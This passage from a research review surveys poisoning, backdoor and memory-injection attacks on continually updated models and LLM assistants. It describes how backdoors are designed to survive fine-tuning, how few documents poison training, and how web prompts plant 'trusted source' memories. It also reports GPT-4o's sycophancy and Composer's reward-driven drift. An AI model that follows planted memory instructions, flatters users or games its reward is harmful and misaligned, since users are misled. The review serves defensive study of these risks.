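| Two stages, successful attacks only | 59.4% | 28.2% |

Computing the attacks in advance gave the best defence against transfer attacks but the worst against adaptive ones, where it did worse than no defence. This is probably because training moves the model's boundaries, so the stored attacks no longer target the weak points of the resulting model. The method ranked the same way on pictures of clothing. On two of the four data sets, recomputing the attacks also left the model weaker against adaptive attacks than no adversarial training. Only the two-stage method improved on the undefended model in all four.

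Cairns and colleagues therefore propose that researchers measure robustness on the final deployed model, using attacks built against that model. On an endless stream, each update produces a new deployed model, so an operator who follows this rule has to repeat the test after every update.

The same problem affects the rejection of suspicious inputs. Fuzzy ARTMAP scores how well each input fits the winning box, and an operator might reject inputs with low scores. Before adversarial training, a randomly chosen attacked digit had a 72 per cent chance of scoring lower than a clean one. After training on successful attacks, the chance was 38 per cent, which is worse than chance. A threshold set before the update would tend to reject clean images and accept attacked ones.

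### Defences that adapt after deployment

In their 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues argue that no single model is likely to withstand every future kind of evasion. They cite a benchmark on which the best defence was right on only 3.3 per cent of images under the worst attack. They propose to judge a defence by how it recovers instead. A defence has adversarial resilience if it meets four conditions:

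1. It stays accurate on unaltered inputs.
2. It keeps its error low against attacks it has already met.
3. It limits the error, less strictly, against an attack that has just appeared.
4. It brings that error down to the stricter limit within a short, fixed time.

This requires more than resilience in the sense of harm fading once an attack stops, because here the attacker may continue. The defence has to learn from attacked inputs while it is in use, usually without knowing their correct labels or what they looked like before the attack. An attacker who knows this can send inputs meant to spoil the adaptation, so the defence against evasion exposes the model to poisoning.

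Dai and colleagues avoid this danger in a simpler version of the problem, called continual adaptive robustness. The defender learns how a new attack works, for instance from a published paper, and generates examples of it from trusted training data, so the attacker's own inputs never enter the training set.

Even then, forgetting remains a problem. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) introduced four kinds of attack one after another on three image datasets. Plain fine-tuning on each new attack weakened the model against earlier ones. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) reports the same gradual loss and tries to limit it by combining several specialised parts of a network.

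Dai and colleagues (2025) add a penalty on how far an attack moves the network's raw outputs from their values on the clean image. They prove that if two attacks both move these outputs only slightly, the model's average losses under the two can't differ by much, apart from a sampling error. The penalty raised accuracy by 5.48 per cent when an image counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all three attacks tested. The proof gives no upper limit on how much of this protection later fine-tuning could remove.

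Test-time adaptation is a more exposed kind of update, in which a model adjusts itself to the unlabelled inputs it is classifying, for example when fog changes a camera's pictures. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which a few malicious inputs greatly reduced the accuracy of such models, and extends the threat to models that adapt separately for each participant in federated learning.

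Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, studied a service that adapts to batches of inputs from many users. Their simulated attacker knew the original model but not the adaptation method or anyone else's inputs, and did not need the original training data. The model gave the attacker's chosen label to about 90 per cent of inputs with the attacker's trigger, while the overall mix of predictions stayed close to normal. An operator without correct labels would have little else to monitor. The existing defences that Nguyen and Nguyen tried did not stop the attack. Because the damage occurs in the same update as the attack, forgetting the attack quickly afterwards would not have protected the victims.

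### Where experiments and proofs meet

One successful attack shows that a defence fails against that kind of attacker, but when every attack fails, the attacks may have been too weak or too few. Wang and colleagues predicted from their theory that an attacker could steer the learner quickly at some strict filter thresholds, yet the poisoned examples in their experiment failed to do so. In their theory, the number of poisoned examples needed grows in proportion to the logarithm of the precision, but the constant multiplying the logarithm is large when the filter is strict. The attack succeeded when they raised the learning rate, which lowers the constant. If they had tested only the original learning rate, these thresholds would have looked safe.

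The Slab filter did well against attackers who kept pushing in one direction, although Hu and Duan proved that penalty-type defences can fail to converge under such attacks. The two results apply to different settings. The filter relied on clean data, which the learners in the theorem do not have. The experiment counted wrong answers, whereas the theorem is about parameters, which can move a long way before any answer changes. The honest data in the experiment also never shifted, which suits a fixed filter.

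The available bounds for neural networks allow harm to grow at every update, whereas backdoors on CIFAR seemed to weaken. The two results are compatible because the bounds describe only the worst case. But ten tasks are too few to show whether a backdoor would eventually disappear.

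## Experiments on language models that are fine-tuned repeatedly

Before a chatbot is released, pretraining on a vast collection of text teaches the model to continue any passage, and safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Companies often fine-tune the result again, for example on medical questions or their own program code. Each later update may erode the safety training, but it may also have the benefit of eroding a backdoor that someone planted earlier.

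An operator therefore wants L close to 1 for refusals and well below 1 for poison. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured both with the attack success rate. For refusals, this is the share of harmful requests the model answers. For a backdoor, it is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen behaviour.

### Why harmless data weakens refusals

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 school mathematics problems. Although none of the problems was harmful, the model then answered 66 per cent of harmful requests. It answered 46.4 per cent when they fine-tuned it on 10,000 programming tasks instead, and 6.2 per cent when they used 5,000 sentences from film reviews.

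The simplest explanation is forgetting. Training on mathematics problems doesn't reward refusals, so it can change the parameters that produced them. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation. Pretraining uses far more text than safety training, and earlier research suggests that further training tends to pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

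Some examples change a model more than others, and the size of an example's gradient measures how much. Bach and colleagues computed a separate gradient for each of 10,000 examples from Dolly, a public collection of harmless instructions and answers. Answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the fifth of examples with the largest gradients and about 200 tokens in the fifth with the smallest. A chatbot usually replies at length, so it assigns a low probability to a one-word answer, and learning to give one takes a large change.

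They then fine-tuned two models on 3,000 Dolly examples, chosen either by gradient length or at random. For Qwen2.5 7B, the attack success rate rose from 2.1 per cent to 18.4 per cent with the examples that had the longest gradients, to 12.7 per cent with random examples, and to 5.8 per cent with examples whose gradients were near the median length. The order was the same for Llama 3.1 8B. Models trained on the examples with the longest gradients also ended up with output probabilities closer to those of the pretrained model, as the account predicts. The evidence about gradient direction is weaker, because the longest gradients pointed towards the pretrained parameters only slightly more than other gradients did, and only in the last layer.

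Earlier work that these experiments build on also found that small random changes to a safety-trained model's parameters leave its refusals intact, but once the changes pass a certain size, the refusals vanish almost at once. A series of updates could therefore bring a model close to that threshold while every test of its refusals still gave normal results.

### Keeping refusals through one update

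If the problem is forgetting, methods from continual learning should help. Alssum and colleagues imagined a company that fine-tunes a model on data its customers upload. The company first trains the model on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look suspicious. It then runs one update on the customer's data, some of which may be harmful.

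The experiments compared six methods for reducing forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the safety examples. Learning without forgetting penalises changes in the network's internal activity on the customer's data. Dark experience replay stores some safety examples (250 in these experiments) along with the safety-trained model's raw outputs on them, and penalises any departure from those outputs.

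Elastic weight consolidation did poorly, with a success rate of 44.8 per cent after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics data. The table shows how the other two methods did on the mathematics task as the share of harmful data grew.

| Method | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
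| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |

Learning without forgetting looked as good as replay at 10 per cent and collapsed at 20. Alssum and colleagues point out that a model has difficulty imitating another when its training data differ greatly from what the other learned from. Replay also has the advantage that the attacker can't touch the examples on which it compares the two models. (The paper's main results for learning without forgetting give exactly the same success rates with clean data and with 10 per cent harmful data, on all three tasks. That would be a surprising coincidence for separate training runs, so the 10 per cent figure deserves some caution.)

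Replay also worked on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, where it reduced the success rate from about 80 per cent to 7.1 and 4.0 per cent respectively. However, it made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous. After the mathematics update with 10 per cent harmful data, the model refused 14.4 per cent of these requests, compared with 1.3 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning.

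Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary the strength of the protection during training. Their method minimises

(1 − β)·(error on the new data) + β·(distance from a reference model)

where the distance compares the two models' output probabilities. The weight β rises with an estimate of how risky the current examples are. The estimate comes either from a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity or from a second language model that judges the outputs.

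The experiments covered five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the harshest test, all 300 training examples were harmful, and each model went through them 20 times. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from below 9 per cent to about 97 per cent. The final rate was between 1.7 and 9.1 per cent with the adaptive penalty, and between 4.3 and 14.0 per cent with a constant one. Most of the protection therefore came from using a penalty, whether or not it was adaptive.

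Adapting the penalty helped more against backdoors. Half of the 300 examples paired a trigger with harmful answers, and the other half taught refusals. In four of the five models, ordinary fine-tuning produced a backdoor that worked at least 90 per cent of the time. A constant penalty reduced this to 21–46 per cent, and the adaptive penalty reduced it to 4–18 per cent. The fifth model hardly learned the backdoor even without a defence. The adaptive penalty did less well when 100 examples taught a model to describe itself as completely obedient. On Qwen2.5 7B it lowered the attack's success rate only from 22.8 to 16.0 per cent, perhaps because such examples need not contain anything openly harmful for the risk estimate to detect.

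Both studies tested a single update, so they measured how much harm one round lets in, not how harm builds up. Over many rounds, the adaptive penalty's effect would depend heavily on the choice of reference model. If the operator always uses the original safety-trained model, the penalty pulls each update towards a trusted copy, but if each update uses its predecessor, small losses of safety can add up. On Llama 3.1 8B, the all-harmful update raised the success rate from 0.3 to 3.7 per cent. Ten rises of that size would take it to about 34 per cent.

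### Four updates in a row

Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models on general instructions, then mathematics, then medical exam questions, then reading comprehension, with one pass through each data set. All of the data was harmless. Their defence keeps only the 20% of examples in each batch whose gradient lengths are closest to the median.

The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the models saved after each of the four tasks and over three repetitions.

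| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Gradients near the median | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Random selection also lowered the rate, so part of the benefit probably comes from training on less data. The rest comes from the choice of examples. Keeping the shortest gradients instead gave even lower rates, between 3.0 and 13.3 per cent, but the models learned the new tasks slightly less well.

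Limiting the length of the gradient at every step, a more obvious remedy, reduced the attack's success rate on Qwen2.5 only from 36.7 to 31.2 per cent. As with the centroid detector, capping each step did little to limit the sum of the steps.

The results are averages over the four stages, so they don't show whether refusals declined steadily, dropped sharply after one task or partly recovered. The rate varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 22.5 percentage points for Llama 3.1 under ordinary fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues attribute this variation to differences between the stages. Estimating L would require a separate figure for each stage, and preferably many more than four stages.

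The experiment also did not include an attacker. The filter screens examples only by the length of their gradients, so someone who knew the rule might be able to write harmful examples that pass. The method requires 51 per cent more computation.

### Backdoors under clean fine-tuning

Forgetting would be useful if it removed backdoors as readily as it removes refusals. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests whether backdoors survive further fine-tuning in three small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker plants a backdoor before releasing the model and has no influence afterwards. An unsuspecting user then fine-tunes the model twice on clean data. The first round uses the task that the attacker poisoned, which is classifying film-review sentences as positive or negative. The second adds mathematics and programming,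 mixed with some of the clean film-review data.

The paper gives no figure for the share of poisoned examples at the start, but it was the same for all the attacks that used poisoned data. These are the success rates for Llama 3.2 1B:

| Kind of backdoor | At release | After the first clean round | After the second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger of rare words | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Trigger chosen to be easy to learn | 100% | 77% | 29% |
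| Direct editing of the parameters | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Trigger chosen to persist | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary triggers mostly faded. The edited backdoor was weaker from the start but did not fade. The last kind, which Cui and colleagues designed for the study, still worked at least 99 per cent of the time on all three models. When they reversed the order of the two rounds on Qwen2.5 1.5B, it worked 98 per cent of the time at the end.

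Fading wasn't always permanent either. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the easily learned trigger's success rate fell from 100 per cent to 4 per cent after the first clean round, then rose to 17 per cent after the second. An operator who tested only after the first round would have thought the backdoor was almost gone.

The persistent attack exploits a similarity between two learning tasks. Suppose a clean training step of size η moves the parameters against the clean gradient g(clean). To a first approximation, the model's error on the backdoor task changes by

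−η · g(backdoor) · g(clean)

where the product is positive if the two gradients point partly in the same direction. In that case a clean step also strengthens the backdoor. Clean data then does worse than exert no restoring force, because it pushes the model the wrong way. Cui and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.60 for their trigger and 0.20 for an ordinary one, on a scale where 1 means identical directions.

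That can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary backdoor fell from 100 to 70 per cent on the same data even though its similarity, 0.20, is also positive. The approximation holds only for small steps. The paper's bound has a further term that grows with the square of the total change to the model, and when the similarity is low, this term can outweigh the benefit to the attacker.

A detector that examines the network's internal activity while the model is in use caught 99 per cent of inputs with the persistent trigger, but also flagged 10 per cent of clean inputs.

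### Methods against forgetting can protect the backdoor

The clean film-review sentences in the second round mattered. Cui and colleagues repeated that round on Qwen2.5 1.5B, first without those sentences and then with a method that freezes part of the network.

| Second round | Backdoor success | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full update, no old examples | 67% | 80.8% | 45.8% |
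| Full update with clean old examples | 100% | 87.8% | 46.2% |
| Part of the network frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 9.8% |

Both methods preserved the old skill better, and both preserved the backdoor completely. The old examples contained no poison, but they probably helped preserve the backdoor because the model relied on some of the same parameters for the backdoor and the skill. Replaying stored data can therefore preserve a backdoor even if the operator has carefully cleaned that data.

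This conflicts with the defences for refusals, which also work by preventing forgetting. Dark experience replay and the adaptive penalty both pull the model towards an earlier version of itself. This pull counteracts poison introduced after that version, as it did in the backdoor test by Goel and colleagues, but it may preserve a backdoor that the earlier version already contains. Filtering by gradient length could have a similar effect, since it also reduced ordinary forgetting. On Qwen3 4B, learning medical questions lowered mathematics accuracy by 32.5 percentage points without the filter and by 2.5 with it.

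None of these studies tested a method for preserving refusals on a model that already had a backdoor, so the size of the conflict is unknown. But the structure of the conflict suggests that an operator should care more about the age and origin of the trusted copy than about how strongly the method pulls the model towards it.

### Poisoned documents by number

An attacker must first get enough poisoned data into the stream. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how much is enough. The poison was meant to make the models produce gibberish in response to a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

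Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. With Llama 3.1 8B, the number of poisoned examples the attack needed hardly changed as the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A formula fitted to the results gives the number needed for an 80 per cent success rate as about 30 for 1,000 clean examples and 34 for 100,000. Other formulas would fit almost as well, so it isn't safe to extend this one to much larger data sets. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, a backdoor that switched the language of the answers needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every data set size tested.

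The attacker's share of the data decided the outcome for the centroid detector, where honest points pull a shifted mean back. Clean text doesn't counteract a backdoor in the same way, but it can still cause forgetting if it comes afterwards. Souly and colleagues took Pythia 6.9B, a public model, halfway through its pretraining and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two by the end, so no single value of L can describe the forgetting.

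In a related test, clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched language in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. This soon stopped, but the backdoor itself faded slowly, so for a while it became harder to discover by accident.

Fine-tuning erased backdoors more thoroughly. When all the poisoned examples came first, 100,000 clean ones brought the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B close to zero, however many poisoned examples there had been. Examples that directly contradict the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. 100 German questions with English answers brought the success rate below 30 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero for Pythia. A defender can write such examples without knowing the trigger, but needs to know what the backdoor makes the model do.

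Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the full training that turns a model into a commercial assistant. They cite earlier studies with conflicting results. Most backdoors that bypassed refusals disappeared in one study, but backdoors planted after pretraining persisted in another, especially in large models.

### A fixed count on a growing stream

To keep the number of poisoned documents below 250, a filter must hold their share below 0.025 per cent in a dataset of a million documents and below 0.00025 per cent in one of a hundred million. An operator who collects more data to dilute the poison mostly makes the poisoned documents easier to hide.

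If the operator retrains from scratch on a growing archive, an attacker who adds seven documents to it each month will have added about 250 after three years.

The effect of old poison may fade between updates. If the error recursion also describes this effect, an attacker who adds m poisoned examples per round eventually accumulates the equivalent of m/(1 − L) examples. To reach the equivalent of 250, the attacker needs 125 per round if L is 0.5 but only 25 if L is 0.9. Nobody has tested whether poison from separate updates combines this way, and the Pythia results suggest that the real process is more complicated. Still, the calculation shows how a method that slows forgetting could let an attacker add fewer examples per round.

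Poison may work better in many small doses than in a few large ones. In the fine-tuning experiments, poison spread evenly through the data was more effective than the same amount at the beginning or end. In pretraining, the attack needed more poisoned samples in total when they were packed densely into batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model learns the behaviour only after a certain number of successive training steps that contain it. If that is right, an alarm for sudden bursts of suspicious data would miss the more efficient attack.

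### One user's ratings

Attackers don't always have to write the false text themselves. Some companies periodically train their chatbots on users' ratings of answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a single user who can only write prompts and rate answers. The user asks questions that lead the model to make a false statement some of the time, then approves the false answers and disapproves of the true ones. When the company trains on these ratings, the model changes for every user, so the attack is broader than one on an assistant's stored memory of one person.

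In the standard test, the company trained Zephyr 7B in one update on 2,000 ratings, 200 of which came from the attacker. The model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5 per cent of multiple-choice questions before training and in up to 65 per cent afterwards. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to about 81 per cent. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so routine evaluation would have missed the attack.

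The number of poisoned ratings again mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned ratings among roughly 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73 per cent of the time.

Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the danger because they include the false answer. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the invented animal or the news, the model went back to its original answers even with 2,000 malicious ratings out of 5,000. With 5,000 out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16 per cent of the time. Insecure programming was the exception. After the standard attack with 200 ratings, 60 per cent of the model's programs for open-ended tasks contained the security flaw that the attacker had rewarded. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer something it can already do is easier than teaching it a new fact that contradicts what it knows.

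The result also depends on the simulated company accepting all ratings without filtering them and letting one account supply 200 on the same subject. A limit of five per account would force the attacker to control 40 accounts, which would make the attack harder but not impossible. The limit would have to apply over the whole life of the stream, since one account supplying five ratings a week would reach 200 in 40 weeks.

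Repeated updates could make this attack stronger or weaker. The attacker can reward only what the model produces, and a model that has begun to favour a false claim produces it more often. But training has less effect once the model is nearly certain of an answer. Hillel and colleagues simulated only one update, so which effect would be larger over a year of updates is an open question.

### Many rounds against an attacker who adapts

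None of these studies tested a defence over many rounds against an adaptive adversary. The table shows what each study did after the model was safety-trained or backdoored.

| Study | Later updates | Bad data in them | Attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alssum and colleagues | One | 0–30% | Fixes the data in advance |
| Goel and colleagues | One | Up to 100% | Fixes the data in advance |
| Bach and colleagues | Four | None | None |
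| Cui and colleagues | Two | None | Acts only before release |
| Souly and colleagues | One further run of training | None | Acts only before that run |
| Hillel and colleagues | One | Usually 10% | Rates the current model's answers once |

The certified reward model of Bose and colleagues comes closest to such a test. It covers adaptive attackers on an endless stream of data, but it learns only 30 parameters.

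A proper experiment would run for dozens of updates and let an attacker examine each released model before choosing the next batch of data. It would train a second copy on the same stream without the poison, to separate the attacker's effect from ordinary forgetting. It would also have to report refusal rates and backdoor success rates after every update, since averages and final scores can hide a collapse in refusals or the return of a backdoor.

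An attacker who could watch the model after each update might keep raising the share of harmful data until the refusals failed, as they did under Learning without Forgetting.

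## Reports from deployed systems

Some companies now update a model several times a day on data from its users. In a few months they can run more updates than any of the experiments on language models did. But they publish little about attacks, and the victims of the best-known attacks on learning systems gave few details about what happened to the model.

### Tay and the spam filters

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee of Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. PCWorld reported at the time that Lee did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that when users typed "repeat after me", Tay both repeated and learned whatever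 came next.

If Tay learned the phrases people typed, rather than only repeating them, the harm could have continued after people stopped typing them. Tay was online too briefly for anyone outside Microsoft to find out whether it had learned them, or whether ordinary conversations would have undone the damage.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) point out in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that Tay could update itself from live Twitter data without anyone's approval. They argue that people should have screened the data and reviewed each new version, which would have been little trouble compared with the scandal. These checks would probably have stopped an attack as crude as the one on Tay, but a reviewer who sees one small change at a time could still miss a slow attack.

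Spam filters have faced more persistent attackers. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in the laboratory that an attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes real attempts on Google's Gmail. Some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail, hoping that the filter would learn to let it through. Google saw at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any of them changed how the filter classified mail.

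Bursztein recommends three safeguards, which differ in how well they hold up over many updates. An operator can cap the number of examples that each user contributes. This limits the attacker's share of the data, which determined how far an attacker could move the centroid detector. But Bursztein also describes an active black market in accounts, which such limits helped to create, so in practice a cap means that an attacker has to pay for each extra share of the data.

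An operator can also compare each new filter with the previous one on the same mail. This check limits the change in any one update, but small changes can still add up. Comparing the new filter with a much older one as well would reveal the accumulated change, although some of it would be legitimate.

Bursztein suggests a "golden dataset" of normal messages and known attacks that every new filter must classify correctly before release. Because this set stays fixed, the protection composes across updates, but it covers only the kinds of message in the set, and spammers keep inventing new ones.

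### Models updated every few hours

Developers adjust most language models in large steps before release, not during conversations, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in January 2026. Praising a chatbot's answer therefore does not change its parameters immediately, though the praise may enter a later update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT.

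Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours. At that pace, 1,000 updates would take about seven months.

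Jain gives a simplified version of the reward that trains Tab. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. Training therefore favours a suggestion if users accept it more than 25 per cent of the time. Suppose that honest programmers accept some insecure line of code 5 per cent of the time, and that attackers always accept it. The attackers then need to make up about 21 per cent of the people who see that suggestion. That would be hopeless for a common piece of code, but it might take only a handful of accounts for a library that few people use. (The real reward is more complicated, and attackers can reward only suggestions that the model already makes.)

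Before releasing a new version of Composer, Cursor tests it for significant regressions. In its two reports, Cursor doesn't mention hostile users or a limit on how much one user account can influence training. It also doesn't say whether engineers can go back to an earlier version, though a company that keeps old versions could presumably do so.

Jackson and colleagues describe an unintended drift in Composer's behaviour. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits, and code it never wrote could not lower its score. Over successive updates, it therefore asked more clarifying questions and made fewer risky edits. Without a correction, they write, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the drift by monitoring the model in use and changed the reward. The cause was a flaw in the reward, but the effect resembled that of a time-coupled attack. Presumably many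 of the intermediate versions had passed the tests before release.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4o began to flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions after an update in April 2025. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The updated model did well in automated tests, and users who tried it early liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

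OpenAI began the release on a Thursday. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday the company started a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. So a large company can undo an update quickly when the fault is obvious and recent. If poison had entered gradually over the five major updates, OpenAI would first have had to work out which version was still clean.

### Assistants with stored memories

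Many assistants now keep notes between conversations, such as a user's preferences or details of past projects. The stream then changes the text that a model reads, but not its parameters. A false note can keep its full effect (L = 1) until someone deletes it, which removes the poison completely.

Microsoft (2026) found businesses already trying to plant such notes. A website offers a button labelled "Summarize with AI", which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the site as a trusted source. Among links from 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 real businesses. Free software makes the buttons easy to add.

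These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft did not measure how many changed an assistant's memory or a later recommendation. It says only that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a 2026 example from the security firm Forcepoint. Hidden text on a web page names a company as the official provider of emergency travel bookings. An assistant reads the page and stores the claim. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends that company. According to TechRadar, researchers have demonstrated such attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

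In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that most demonstrations of memory poisoning still come from researchers and that attackers do not yet use it widely. Kasabji also warns that testing an assistant in one sitting reveals very little about how it will behave after weeks of accumulated memory.

### When the memory is not empty

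The best-known laboratory figures come from MINJA, an attack introduced in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025). The attacker, an ordinary user of an assistant whose memory many people share, asks plausible questions that contain a false instruction. The assistant stores these questions and its answers as examples for later use. The attacker then shortens the instruction step by step until the stored entries look harmless. More than 95 per cent of attempts to plant an entry succeeded, and more than 70 per cent of attacks led to the wrong answer. The paper concludes that the attack would also work in realistic deployments.

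Sunil, Sinha and colleagues disputed this in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), arguing that the earlier tests used idealised conditions, with little in memory before the attack. They tested an assistant that looks up health records for hospital staff. The attacker wanted questions about one patient to return another patient's data. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

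| Memory before the attack | Entries consulted per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate entries | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate entries | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate entries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The assistant consulted the stored entries whose wording was closest to the new question. A normal question contains only one patient's number, while a malicious entry contains two, so legitimate entries tended to match better and be used instead. Legitimate data therefore hindered the attack, much as it did with the centroid detector. Sending four malicious prompts instead of two made little difference.

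Sunil and colleagues expect attacks on real hospital systems, with millions of records, to be much harder still, but this may be too optimistic. Two of the six memory entries were about the targeted patient and probably gave much of the protection. A patient nobody had asked about would have no such entries, however large the memory. The experiment also covered only one pair of patients.

With Llama, the assistant stored nearly all the poisoned entries, but they had no effect when it consulted three entries per question. When it consulted ten, more than a quarter of attacks succeeded. A short test would miss this danger, because an operator could raise that setting months after an attack and activate poison that had been harmless until then.

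Sunil and colleagues also tried a defence that gives each new entry a trust score, stores only entries with high scores, and lowers the scores as entries age. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidate entries, including the good ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 entries, of which 54 were malicious, and gave every one of them the highest possible score. The ageing rule, meant to reduce the influence of poisoned entries over time, had nothing to act on in the first run and removed nothing in the second. The scores also used the correct answers from the test data, which a hospital would not have.

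*Utility Under Attack* (2026) criticises research on memory poisoning for reporting mainly how often attacks succeed, and seldom how useful a system remains under attack or how much a defence degrades it when nobody attacks. Attack success alone is not enough to judge a defence, because an empty memory is perfectly safe but useless. For a system that runs for years, the degradation without an attack may matter most, because it affects the operator every day.

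### Campaigns to spoil training data

In 2026 some opponents of AI companies encouraged people to publish false or corrupted material for future models to learn from. Artists also use tools such as Nightshade, which alters images in ways that people hardly notice but that make models learn from them less well. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, these efforts probably won't do much to large commercial models, because companies filter and review their data before training. The article describes specialist models in hospitals, banks and government agencies as more exposed, since they often learn from narrower data with fewer checks.

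The few hundred documents found to be enough to plant a backdoor all taught the same response to the same trigger. Documents from thousands of campaigners who each publish different nonsense would not add up in the same way. A small group that agreed on a trigger would therefore be a more serious threat than a large movement without one.

### Hard to carry out, or hard to see

None of these accounts contains a confirmed case of an attacker steering a deployed model over many updates, possibly because such attacks are hard. Raff and colleagues rate poisoning as "unrealistic" for the average company when the attacker lacks full knowledge of the system. They argue that thorough evaluations often find it ineffective, and that anyone able to alter a lot of data usually has easier ways to do harm. They looked for real cases in a public catalogue of attacks on AI and in well-known papers, and found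 no poisoning by an attacker with limited knowledge. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models many others build on.

Their search excluded attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as the one on Tay, so it left out a crude method that has worked in public. They also chose the values in their cost calculation by judgement. Because they put the probability of poisoning close to zero, its expected cost is also close to zero, however much damage an attack could do.

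The proposed remedies suit a stored archive better than a stream. One is to sign every example and its label cryptographically, so that nobody can alter them later without detection. A signature on a user's rating proves that the rating has not changed since the user gave it, but not that it was honest. Another remedy is to go back to data from before an attack, which requires the operator to know when the attack began.

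The other possibility is that attacks happen without anyone noticing or reporting them. OpenAI's tests missed a change in behaviour that became obvious within days of release, and a backdoor would be much harder for users to notice. Few companies may be looking for attacks. Raff and colleagues cite a survey in which only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to making their models robust.

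The published record can't settle the question. To find out what the campaigns against Gmail achieved, Google would need a second filter trained on the same mail without the spammers' reports. It could build one afterwards by removing the reports it knows to be false, but comparing the two filters would show only the effect of the attackers it had caught. Disclosure is also selective, because companies have little reason to announce that someone has quietly manipulated their products, while firms that sell security, including Microsoft and Forcepoint, have good reason to publicise new threats.

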